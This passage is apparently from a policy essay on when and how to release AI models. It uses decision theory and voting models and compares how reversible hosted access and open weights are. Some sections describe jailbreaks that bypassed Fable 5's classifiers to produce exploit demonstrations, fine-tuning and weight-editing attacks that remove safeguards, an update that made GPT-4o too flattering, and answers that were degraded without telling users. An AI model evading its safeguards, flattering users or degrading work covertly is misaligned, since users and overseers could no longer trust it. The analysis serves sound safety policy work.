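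Deferring a decision has no quasi-option value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual of cost-benefit analysis, states that there is nothing to gain by delay if more information cannot resolve the ignorance. A panel that holds the model for six months without assigning anyone to test it accepts the drawbacks of delay without gaining any information from it.

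Information can also be too weak to change the decision. Suppose the hosted trial is right 80% of the time, whether or not the model is safe. The plan is then worth 41 points instead of 63.5, still much better than publishing now. But if the trial were right only 53% of the time, its result would be worth nothing, because the panel at 0.7 would withhold the weights even after a good result. Before deferring, the members could ask each other which result would change their votes, because if no plausible result would, they are deferring for some reason other than the information.

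The panel must also be able to act on what it learns. The figure of 63.5 holds only if the panel publishes after a good result and ends the service after a bad one. If it deadlocks again in six months and the weights stay unpublished whatever the trial showed, the trial is worth only 11. Deadlock after a bad result is more dangerous, because if the fallback by then is to continue whatever is running, the panel could leave an unsafe model online.

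Delay can also lose more value than the information adds. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. The panel needs to consider how much the later choice is still worth. If a rival publishes a similar model in the meantime, publishing in six months might yield 10 points instead of 75. Holding and testing would then be worth 7, less than the 10 from publishing now. The hosted trial would still be worth 18, mostly because users benefit from the model while the panel is learning.

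The OECD gives global warming as a case where both acting and waiting cause irreversible losses. Governments that delay cutting emissions avoid spending money they cannot recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. Similarly, a withheld model might have helped hospitals find and repair weaknesses in their software. If break-ins during the six months cause a loss of 60 points that access to the model would have prevented, the value of holding and testing falls from 52.5 to −7.5.

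Deferral also fails when people can learn about a system only by deploying it. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish "independent learning", in which the information comes from elsewhere, from "dependent learning", in which people get it only by going ahead with development. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down, but an oil company probably has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California. The case for some development is stronger when learning is dependent.

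How much development is needed to get the information is a separate question. Fisher and Hanemann criticise an earlier model for assuming that any development, however small, provides all the information. A trial with a thousand testers is small compared with a public launch, as an exploratory well is compared with an oil field. If a thousand testers reveal nearly everything, there is no reason to start with a million. But if serious misuse is so rare that it would show up only among a million users, the small trial will look reassuring and reveal little.

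Hosted access also shows what people do with a model only while the developer controls it. It may reveal little about what happens once the weights are open, when people can download them, retrain the model and strip out its safeguards. The developer could instead pay a team to test such changes on the developer's own computers, which would be independent learning. If only publication would answer the question, the answer would come too late for the panel's decision about that model, though it could still help with the next one. For that reason, publishing a weaker model first might be the closest thing to an exploratory well.

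The conditions matter more than any general belief in waiting, and there is little evidence about how large quasi-option value tends to be. A 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, described by the OECD, found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that quasi-option value made less difference than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Corrigan and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2008 survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake. Losing the chance to learn for another year accounted for more than three quarters of what people would pay to improve the lake. The Iowa sample was small and the respondents were only answering a survey, and neither study gives a figure that the panel can apply to its own decision.

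In the OECD's two-period example, waiting is always better than committing to preserve the forest forever, provided that some possible finding would justify development. This conclusion needs no estimate, because waiting keeps the forest standing for now and allows a later decision to keep it standing. Likewise, "hold and decide again in six months" cannot be worse than a permanent ban for a single decision maker with costless reviews, but it can be worse for a group.

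### Why voters can reject what they would later support

The calculations so far treat the panel as one person who will follow the evidence. But members of a group may share the same information and still not know which of them will gain from a change. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how this uncertainty can make a majority reject a change that a majority would support once it had happened.

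Their example concerns opening a country to trade, but the same proportions can apply to ten software firms voting on whether to make a model's weights public. Four of the firms already build on free models and would gain 2 points each. The other six sell products based on their own models. Two of those six would adapt and gain 2 points each, while the other four would lose 2 points each. Publication would therefore benefit six of the ten firms and bring a net gain of 12 − 8 = 4 points.

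None of the six firms knows whether it would be one of the two winners or the four losers. Each expects a payoff of (2 × 2 − 4 × 2) ÷ 6, or about −0.67 points, so it votes no, and the proposal fails by six votes to four. If the weights had already become public, a vote to keep them public would have passed by six to four. This happens even though every firm is rational, none is afraid of risk, and all of them know how many firms would win.

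Uncertainty can also produce the opposite mistake, in which a majority accepts a reform that harms most voters. Fernandez and Rodrik give an example in which 90% of voters expect a small gain and 70% of all voters end up losing. But voters who mistakenly accept a reform discover how it affects them and can repeal it, while voters who mistakenly reject one learn nothing that would change their next vote. Over repeated votes, this creates a bias toward the status quo even if the two mistakes were equally common at first.

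Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments imposed them against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' strongest defender. The pattern fits the theory, but four countries are too few to rule out other explanations. Some companies may have changed their minds, while others may have closed, leaving the exporters.

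The argument gives a reason to doubt a default that blocks hosted access until a majority wants it, because the majority may never find out what it is missing. It gives much less support to publishing weights, because it depends on voters being able to reverse a mistaken approval, and they cannot recall weights that others have copied. When mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals would both be permanent, the bias against release loses its clearest disadvantage.

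A temporary trial does not always solve the problem. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, workers have to pay in advance to find out whether they can succeed in the growing industry. If they expect the reform to end soon, they may not recover that payment, so they can vote against a temporary reform they would have accepted as permanent. Hospitals might likewise refuse to train staff on an AI model that could be withdrawn after 60 days. The trial would then show the panel only how the AI model performs with untrained staff.

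A long trial creates the opposite difficulty. *Resistance to Reform (2004)*, a comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's model, points out that a reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it, and they may then vote to keep it even if they would have rejected it at the start with full knowledge of its effects. A vote to continue the hospital service after two years is therefore weak evidence that starting it was a good idea, because the vote may show only that the hospitals have reorganised around the service.

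### Why groups stop trials too early, or too late

*Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2009) studies groups that can stop an experiment at any time. A safe option gives every member the same payoff. A risky option suits some members and not others, and each member can find out whether it suits them only while the group is using it. Good news for one member is not evidence about whether the option suits another, but it changes the balance of votes.

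In a hypothetical example, nine hospitals vote by simple majority on whether to use the model or keep their old record system. The old system is worth 5 points a month to each hospital. The model is worth an average of 10 points a month to hospitals it suits and nothing to the rest. Four hospitals have already had a success with it, so they know it suits them. The other five are still unsure, and each has a probability p of being suited.

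Suppose results arrive so fast that the payoffs during the wait hardly matter. The next success is equally likely to come at any of the five unsure hospitals. From the point of view of one of them:

1. If the next success is its own, it gains 5 points a month, because it will have the model and knows that the model suits it.
2. If the next success comes at one of the other four, the satisfied hospitals will have five votes and will keep the model for good. This hospital then expects 10p points instead of a certain 5.
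3. Adding up the five equally likely cases gives 5 + 4 × (10p − 5), which is zero when p = 0.375.

When p is below 37.5%, the unsure hospitals vote to stop. A hospital deciding alone would keep trying at almost any p, since it could drop the model whenever it chose. If p is 30%, stopping also leaves the nine hospitals worse off overall, because the model is worth 4 × 10 + 5 × 3 = 55 points a month to them together, compared with 45 for the old system. The five unsure hospitals still end the trial because they consider only their own expected benefit.

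Strulovici describes two risks that members face when a group tries an option. An unsure member may end up bound to an option that suits only the majority, which he calls the "loser trap". Members who benefit may also lose the option because too many others remain doubtful, which he calls "winner frustration". Both risks make the trial less valuable to members who do not yet know whether they will benefit. As the group becomes very large, each member has so little control over later decisions that they vote as if learning had no value.

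Changing the required share of votes reduces one of these risks but increases the other. A member who could stop using the model whenever it failed them would face neither. The nine hospitals need to vote only if they must all use the same system, so letting each one leave separately would remove most of the problem. People who might suffer from the misuse of open weights can't opt out this way.

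Strulovici's main result, that groups give up on trials too early, also depends on what kind of news arrives. In the hospital example, members learn from successes and become more doubtful when there are none. With a dangerous AI system, the news might instead be occasional disasters, and everyone would grow more confident as time passed without one. Strulovici finds that groups may then continue for too long, because members who have not yet suffered harm ignore those who have. A panel that tracks security breaches at a hosted model is closer to this second case.

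In *Collective experimentation*, Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020) tested a simple model of the good-news version in a laboratory. In theory, groups that vote by majority should experiment too little, and a rule that prevents votes partway through the experiment should do better. In the laboratory, groups with ordinary majority voting did better. This is a reason not to lock a panel into a trial merely because doing so works better in theory, especially when an early vote may be the only way to stop something harmful.

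Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, find that a group deciding on an irreversible project can be better off without the option to wait. Suppose three members vote by majority on a project that lasts two periods. In each period, each member has an equal chance of gaining 8 points or losing 2. When they vote, they know their own result for the first period but not for the second.

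If the choice is now or never, all three members vote yes, because even one who will lose 2 points in the first period expects to gain 3 in the second. Before anyone knows their first-period result, each member expects 6 points in total. If the group can postpone the vote, a member who would lose in the first period prefers to wait, because voting later with better knowledge is worth 2.75 points to her and going ahead now is worth only 1. Half of the time, at least two members are in this position and the group waits. The project then starts late in half of those cases, when at least two members turn out to gain from it in the second period, and otherwise never starts. Being able to postpone therefore lowers each member's expected total to about 5.6 points.

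The loss is small in this example, but a single decision maker could never lose anything by having the option to wait. The group can lose because members who vote to wait do not bear the losses that waiting causes the others. This problem did not arise in the panel's earlier calculation, which assumed that all nine members share the same payoffs. Where members' interests conflict, a deferral default can give every member a lower expected payoff than a rule that forces a decision on the day.

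Impatience can also undermine deferral. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012) models a group that watches shared evidence accumulate and can stop at any moment. Under majority rule, one extremely impatient member can end almost all deliberation. Others who favour the opposite option vote for it early, in case the evidence shifts slightly and the impatient member helps to pass the wrong one. Requiring more than a simple majority can prevent this. On the panel, the impatient member could be a product manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's sales, and the safety researchers might rush to block the release before enough evidence had accumulated.

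### Whether information settles disputes about values

In Chan and Suen's model, evidence changes what members believe but not how confident each must be before choosing an option. All the members see the same evidence and update their beliefs by the same amount, but they require different levels of confidence because their values lead them to weigh the possible mistakes differently.

Suppose the public-health official and the civil-liberties advocate both think there is a 70% chance that the model is safe, and both value later publication of a safe model at 75 points. The official thinks publishing an unsafe model would lose 2,000 points, so she needs to be about 96% sure it is safe to favor publishing. The advocate puts the loss at 100 points and needs to be only 57% sure.

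If the hosted trial shows for certain whether the model is safe, the two members no longer disagree. Nobody would publish a model they knew was unsafe, so it doesn't matter whether doing so would lose 100 points or 2,000, and both members value the trial at 63.5. This is a strong reason to look for decisive evidence, even when the members seem to be arguing about values.

Real tests are seldom decisive. If the trial is right four times out of five, a bad result lowers the probability of safety to about 37%, and both members want to keep the weights back. A good result raises it to about 90%, which satisfies the advocate but not the official. A second good result from a separate, equally accurate test would raise it to about 97%, enough for the official to agree to publish.

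Evidence can end a dispute about values without changing anyone's values if it moves the probability past the level each member requires. It cannot do so if either member's view is absolute, because no test can bring the chance of mass harm to zero or show whether people have a right to run a dangerous model.

Chan and Suen assume that the required levels of confidence stay fixed, so their model cannot show whether people's values change as they learn. The official might think differently after meeting patients whom the AI system had helped, or the advocate after meeting victims of a break-in. Learning might also make them disagree more. In Strulovici's model, everyone begins with the same interests, and the results of the trial divide them into winners and people who are still waiting. A panel that defers in the hope of agreement may find after six months that its members understand the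 facts better but have more to disagree about.

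## How far each form of AI release can be undone

The panel assumed in its calculations that it could end a hosted trial at will but could never recall published weights. Published weights indeed cannot be recalled. Hosted access is easy to switch off, but recent withdrawals burdened customers, and one lasted less than a week once users objected.

### From closed to open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks six ways of releasing an AI system from least to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an application programming interface (API), downloadable weights, and fully open. An API lets customers' own programs send requests to the system. A fully open system comes with everything needed to rebuild it, including the training data. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit but harder for anyone to control.

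Ranked from least to most commitment, the five forms of release are internal use, access for selected testers, hosted access with restricted functions, general hosted access and open weights. Chat pages and APIs are grouped together as hosted access because both leave the model on the developer's servers, which makes them about equally easy to close. Staged release has no fixed place in the ranking because it moves through several of these levels.

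Published methods do not follow this order, because a developer that describes its methods in a paper cannot take the description back, even if it keeps the model on its own servers. Solaiman counts technical papers, training code and training records among the things that help others build a similar model.

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. OpenAI could not undo any stage, because each one made a model's weights public, but it could still decide whether to release the larger versions.

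In 2022 Stability AI began offering hosted access to Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. It planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after hosted access began. A panel following the same plan would have lost the chance to hold its second vote, on publishing the weights. It would also have learned little by then, since Solaiman estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

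### Internal use

If only a developer's own staff use a model, the developer can withdraw it at any moment, without anyone's permission and without cutting off customers. But the developer has to notice that something is wrong, and it can't rely on outsiders to notice first, because they may not know the model exists.

A model can also cause harm while it is being held back. Suppose the panel keeps the model in internal use and orders a test of its hacking ability, as a cautious panel would while it waited. If the developer fails to seal the test off from the internet, the model could break into another company's computers before anyone notices.

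The panel earlier valued holding the model and testing it at 52.5 points, assuming that the tests do no damage. If testing an unsafe model would lose 100 points, the value falls to 52.5 − 0.3 × 100 = 22.5. This is still more than the 10 points from publishing at once, but a fallback of "internal use only" should include rules on how staff may test the model and who watches the tests.

### Access for selected testers

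If testers use a model on the developer's servers, the developer can close their accounts within hours, but it cannot take back what they have learned or saved. Some of what remains is useful, such as a fix for a security flaw that a tester found with the model's help.

Solaiman warns that testers can also share their screens, lend their passwords or pass on the weights if they have them. Letting testers download the weights is therefore a much larger commitment than giving them a login. If the panel sends the weights to a thousand testers, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of keeping them secure, the chance that nobody leaks them is about 37% (0.999^1,000).

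Someone could also steal the weights from the developer's servers, without any tester's involvement, and run the model after the official service has ended. Every promise to withdraw a hosted model therefore depends on the developer's security.

### Hosted access with restricted functions

One fallback for the hospitals was to keep record summaries and switch off code-writing. But a language model has no separate switch for code-writing, because it produces programs and summaries in the same way. The developer has to recognise and block the requests it wants to exclude.

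The developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless as well, so that an attacker who got slightly past the limit would still get nothing dangerous. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as did attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers.

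Developers can change such restrictions quickly. Anthropic originally made Fable 5 give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced language models, without telling the user. Customers discovered this within hours. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make the restriction visible, but kept it in place.

Some users will get around a filter with "jailbreaks", which are ways of phrasing requests that bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, while a "universal" one would unlock a whole class of behaviours. The developer can block a jailbreak after finding it, but attackers keep whatever they already obtained, and a rival that has distilled the model keeps the copied abilities. Restricted service therefore commits the developer to less than full service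 does only to the extent that the filter works.

### General hosted access and the Fable 5 suspension

The US government ended general access to Fable 5 three days after its release. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for every foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to AI Central, requests to the models were returning errors by 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

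Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known. In its later tests, every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, although it says government researchers who tested its safeguards also judged them extremely strong.

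Anthropic was therefore not the only party with the power to undo the release. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably used a type of letter that can impose an export licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. He describes the case as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He notes that rules covering foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

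Restoring the models took far longer than removing them. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after about 18 days. The restored service had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

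Nobody has published a total cost for the suspension. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that one customer, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government. The company, whose programmers included Canadians working from Canada, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would keep advancing during the shutdown. This is a plaintiff's claim, but the reasoning would apply to any firm that builds on a withdrawn model. The suspension was meant to reduce one risk, but it also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while the institute was evaluating the two systems. That evaluation could have told people more about the risks.

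These costs arose after only three days of general access, when customers had not had time to retire their older systems and could still use Opus 4.8 instead.

### Users' dependence and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, after GPT-4o had been the standard model there for 451 days. VentureBeat reported that businesses could still use the old model through the API. ChatGPT users protested at once, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return for some of them. It was back by August 13, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the failure to keep offering it "a miss" in an interview described in Heath's *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (2025).

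The objection was partly practical. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 posts that used the protest's hashtag over nine days. About 13% described reliance on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and about 27% described an emotional bond with it. The posts are evidence of why people protested, but they can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users agreed, because they came from only 381 accounts, all using a slogan for keeping the model.

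An AI system is harder to withdraw for safety reasons when users depend on it emotionally. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI described less "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Users' attachment to GPT-4o gave OpenAI a reason to replace it but also made that harder to do. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that such bonds make later safety changes politically or commercially costly, so regulators have the most room to act before many people form them.

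Users' dependence on GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal, but OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI had also reversed a smaller change in April 2025, an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. A week-old update is easy to reverse because few people have had time to adapt to it.

Customers cannot always get a hosted model back, even if its developer still has it. Wu notes that OpenAI never offered API customers a fixed version of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew. OpenAI removed the API's continually updated version four days after retiring the model from ChatGPT, so anyone who had built a product on it had to adapt to another model.

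As the hospitals come to rely on the service, the panel will become less able to end it. Announcing a closing date at the start would help the hospitals keep a substitute ready.

### Open weights

Nobody can withdraw a published model completely. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, which says there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The developer can delete its download page and publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch. A government could order large websites to remove the files, which would slow new downloads but leave private copies untouched. Large models need expensive hardware, so fewer people can run them than can download them.

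Since recall is impossible, researchers have tried to build safeguards that stay in the weights when somebody modifies the model. The usual safeguards are easy to remove. Developers often add them by fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning mostly added a thin "wrapper" and left the model's underlying abilities intact. Further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research in which people reversed protective techniques with fewer than 100 examples.

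Methods that target the dangerous knowledge itself do somewhat better. "Unlearning" tries to erase that knowledge from a trained model, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant versions withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Leaving the dangerous material out of the original training data works better. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological hazards, and the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to acquiring hazardous biological abilities through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

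That result is encouraging for knowledge a model can do without. It may help less with the panel's main worry, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so a developer could hardly filter out the second ability and keep the first.

Besides fine-tuning a model, attackers can edit individual weights, remove parts of the model or merge it with another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against these attacks. It recommends that developers try to make a model dangerous before they publish it, and judge the release by the most dangerous version they can produce. A reassuring result would still depend on the testers' skill, and outsiders would have years to improve their methods.

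Permanence also has advantages. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model can keep using it even if a government asks the developer to withdraw the model or the developer decides to sell a newer one instead. The Singapore Consensus also acknowledges that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate power. The civil-liberties advocate values open weights largely because nobody can take them back, which is also what the public-health official fears about them.

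### If rivals release something similar

The owner of the software firm might object that withholding the weights achieves little, because another company will soon publish a model just as good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models using a single score that combines many tests. By that measure, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months and about 7 points.

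The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that open models were about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. By contrast, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in August that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its revenue (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). A panel worried about break-ins needs to know the lag in hacking ability, which may differ from the average lag across many subjects.

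These figures also measure only how long open models took to match older closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used scores collected in June to compare each open model with the first closed model to score at least as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could yet say how long open models would take to reach that score.

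The objection is therefore partly right. If the panel's model is among the best in the world, withholding its weights will probably delay an open equivalent by only months. A six-month deferral is longer than the average lag, so a similar open model may exist before the panel votes again. A four-month delay can still be valuable if hospitals use hosted access during it to find and repair weaknesses in their networks. If nobody does this work, the delay protects hospitals only until a similar open model is released.

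A rival's release does not automatically make publication the better choice either. In the earlier example, publishing after six months gained 75 points if the model was safe and lost 200 if it was not, so the panel needed to be about 73% sure of its safety. If a rival's equivalent model removes nine tenths of both the benefit and the harm, the figures fall to 7.5 and 20. The stakes are smaller, but the panel still needs to be about 73% sure. The rival's release strengthens the case for publication if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, for example because criminals already have all they need while researchers still gain from a second model.

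The table sets out what a developer or government can take back once each form of release has begun.

| Form of release | What can be undone | How fast, and by whom | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use by staff | At once by the developer, after it notices a problem | Harm done during tests, code already in use, stolen weights, published methods |
| Selected testers | Access to the developer's servers, but not downloaded copies | Within hours, by the developer or under a government order | Saved outputs, testers' knowledge, leaked copies |
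| Hosted access with restricted functions | Single functions, or the whole service | Hours for the service, but days or weeks for a new filter; by the developer, sometimes under government pressure | Information from jailbreaks, distilled abilities |
| General hosted access | The whole service, or a recent update | Within hours, by the developer or under a government order; longer in practice if users depend on it | Outputs, distilled abilities, users' dependence, customers' losses from the shutdown |
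| Open weights | The official download page and future updates, but not existing copies | The page at once, by the developer; the copies never | Every copy and modified version, including those without safeguards |

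## How much agreement an irreversible release should need

The panel requires six votes for every option, even though it could end hosted access within hours but could never recall published weights. Requiring more votes for publication seems natural. How many more depends on the harm of a bad release compared with the harm of blocking a good one, how far the members' votes can be trusted as evidence, and what happens if the vote fails.

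### Votes as evidence

Suppose first that all nine members want the same thing and disagree only about whether the model is safe. Each member judges correctly with probability q, both when the model is safe and when it is unsafe. Their errors are independent. Before anyone votes, the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The number of votes that justifies publication then follows in four steps.

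1. If q is 0.7, a member votes to publish a safe model with probability 0.7 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Each vote for publication therefore multiplies the odds of safety by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33, and each vote against divides them by the same number.
2. Votes on opposite sides cancel out, so only the margin matters. After a margin of m votes for publication, the odds of safety are (q/(1 − q))ᵐ to 1.
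3. Publishing is the better choice if those odds are at least as large as the loss ratio, which is the loss from a bad release divided by the loss from a wrongly blocked one.
4. Taking logarithms gives the smallest margin that justifies publication:

margin ≥ ln(loss from a bad release ÷ loss from a wrongly blocked one) ÷ ln(q ÷ (1 − q))

With q at 0.7 and a loss ratio of 10, the formula gives 2.72. Nine votes can only split by an odd margin, so the panel needs a margin of three, which is a vote of six to three. A loss ratio of 100 gives 5.43, so the panel needs a margin of seven, which is a vote of eight to one.

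| Accuracy of each member | Votes needed if the loss ratio is 10 | If it is 100 | If it is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | More than nine members can supply | More than nine members can supply |
| 70% | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Nobody knows how accurate safety reviewers are about rare disasters, because there are too few disasters to check them against. The formula is more useful for working backward from a panel's voting threshold to the relative harm it implies, which can then be compared with the panel's stated fears. If reviewers are 70% accurate, a panel that requires six votes treats a bad release as between 2.3 and 12.7 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked one, while one that requires all nine treats it as at least 377 times as harmful.

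The formula gives a margin of votes, not a percentage. A margin of three requires all three votes on a panel of three, six votes (two thirds) on a panel of nine, and 52 votes on a panel of 101. A fixed share such as two thirds therefore requires much stronger evidence from a large group than from a small one, as long as the members judge independently.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give a more general version that allows for members of unequal ability and an initial leaning towards one answer. If the panel starts out 70% confident that the model is safe, that confidence counts as one extra vote for publication. The best rule gives more weight to members who are better judges. Someone who is right 90% of the time should count for about 2.6 members who are right 70% of the time.

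The general version also shows how a panel can apply its caution twice. Suppose each member catches 95% of unsafe models but clears only 60% of safe ones. A vote to publish then multiplies the odds of safety by 12, while a vote against divides them by only about 2.4. Even with a loss ratio of 100, four votes out of nine would justify publication. If members already vote no at the slightest doubt, also requiring eight votes will block many models that the panel's evidence supports publishing.

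The loss ratio depends on values, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still want different thresholds. The public-health official put the loss from publishing an unsafe model at 2,000 points, while the civil-liberties advocate put it at 100. Both valued publishing a safe one after six months at 75. If the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe and each voter is right 70% of the time, the official should ask for seven votes and the advocate for five. They are more likely to agree on a threshold before they know which model it will apply to.

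### When members make the same mistakes

The calculation fails if the members share their mistakes. Suppose the panel consists of three groups of three, and each group relies on a single test report. The nine votes then contain only three independent judgements. A unanimous vote raises the odds of safety to 12.7 to 1 instead of about 2,050 to 1, which is enough to justify publication if the loss ratio is 10 but not if it is 100. A vote of six to three raises the odds to only 2.33 to 1, which is too low to justify publication at either loss ratio.

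A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before nine members vote on it. There is a 10% chance that they all followed one source, which is right 70% of the time, and a 90% chance that they judged independently, each with the same accuracy. An eight-to-one vote for safety shows that they did not all follow the same source, so the odds that the system is safe are about 377 to 1. A nine-to-nothing vote is much more likely to come from copying than from nine separate judgements, so the odds are only about 3.5 to 1. In practice, members usually share some but not all of their evidence, but the possibility of copying still weakens the evidence from a unanimous vote.

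The Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, seems to anticipate this with a rule that a court had to acquit if it voted unanimously to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* interprets this rule, along with the prescribed order of voting, as a protection against courts whose judges were not free to decide for themselves.

A release panel can protect the independence of its members' judgements by assigning separate teams to test the model and asking each member for a written assessment before the discussion starts. Raising the threshold from six votes to eight is a poor substitute if all eight people rely on the same report. The panel would also gain little from a rule that blocked release whenever the vote in favour was unanimous.

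### What a second vote changes

The discussion so far applies when a failed vote is final. If the panel can vote again, what members expect from the second vote changes how they vote in the first. Messner and Polborn, who found that being able to wait can leave a group worse off, also worked out the best threshold for a group that can wait.

In a two-period model, members first vote on an irreversible project knowing only whether they gain or lose in the first period. If they reject it, they vote again once they know whether they gain or lose in the second. Members vote on their interests rather than on evidence about safety, so this argument for a supermajority is separate from any based on such evidence.

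If there is only one vote, simple majority is the best rule in the symmetric case. To see what the second vote adds, take the earlier example, in which each member has an even chance of gaining 8 points or losing 2 in each period, but with nine members instead of three. Going ahead at once is still worth 1 point to a member who loses 2 in the first period. What waiting is worth to her depends on the threshold:

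- **Five votes:** waiting is worth 2.2 points, because the project will probably pass next time, when she may benefit from it. She votes to wait.
- **Six votes:** waiting is worth 1.3 points. She still votes to wait.
- **Seven votes:** waiting is worth only 0.5 points, because the project may never pass. She votes to go ahead.

Under a five-vote rule, the project starts at once only if at least five members gain from it immediately, which happens half the time. Under a seven-vote rule, everyone votes for it and it always starts at once. A higher threshold can make a good project more likely to pass because members can no longer count on getting it later.

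With bad projects, the higher threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose each member either gains 2.3 points or loses 7.7. A member who currently gains still expects to lose 0.4 points overall if the project goes ahead. Under a five-vote rule she votes for it anyway, because she expects the others to pass it next time, and waiting would lose her about 0.7 points. Under a six-vote rule waiting loses her only 0.1 points, so she votes against it.

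Messner and Polborn then suppose that the group must choose one threshold for all its projects, with every balance of gains and losses equally likely. The best threshold lies between 7/11 and 2/3 of the members, or about 63.6% to 66.7%. For nine members, that means six votes. Simple majority is the worst threshold they consider, worse even than unanimity.

But even with the best threshold, any group of more than five members would be better off on average if it had to make a final decision at the first vote. Messner and Polborn find that the group can avoid this problem by using different thresholds for the two votes. If the first threshold is near simple majority and the second is much higher, the option to wait does no harm, because members who want the project have a reason to approve it now. They doubt that many groups could enforce such a rule, since somebody can always present an old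 project as a new one. An AI developer could do this by retraining the model slightly and giving it a new version number.

A low first threshold would also be dangerous for open weights. The worst outcome in the model is that some members lose a bounded number of points, and the model doesn't include disasters that harm outsiders.

Messner and Polborn also tested what happens if the group can sometimes cancel a project at no cost after it has started. The best threshold stays between 7/11 and 3/4 rather than returning to a simple majority. They assume that cancelling needs the same supermajority as starting, so decisions tend to last and members have to consider both periods when they vote. This is a reason for requiring six votes even to grant hosted access, but not for requiring six votes to switch it off, because in the model members learn their results on schedule and never face a break-in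 that gets worse while they argue.

### A reversible option against an irreversible one

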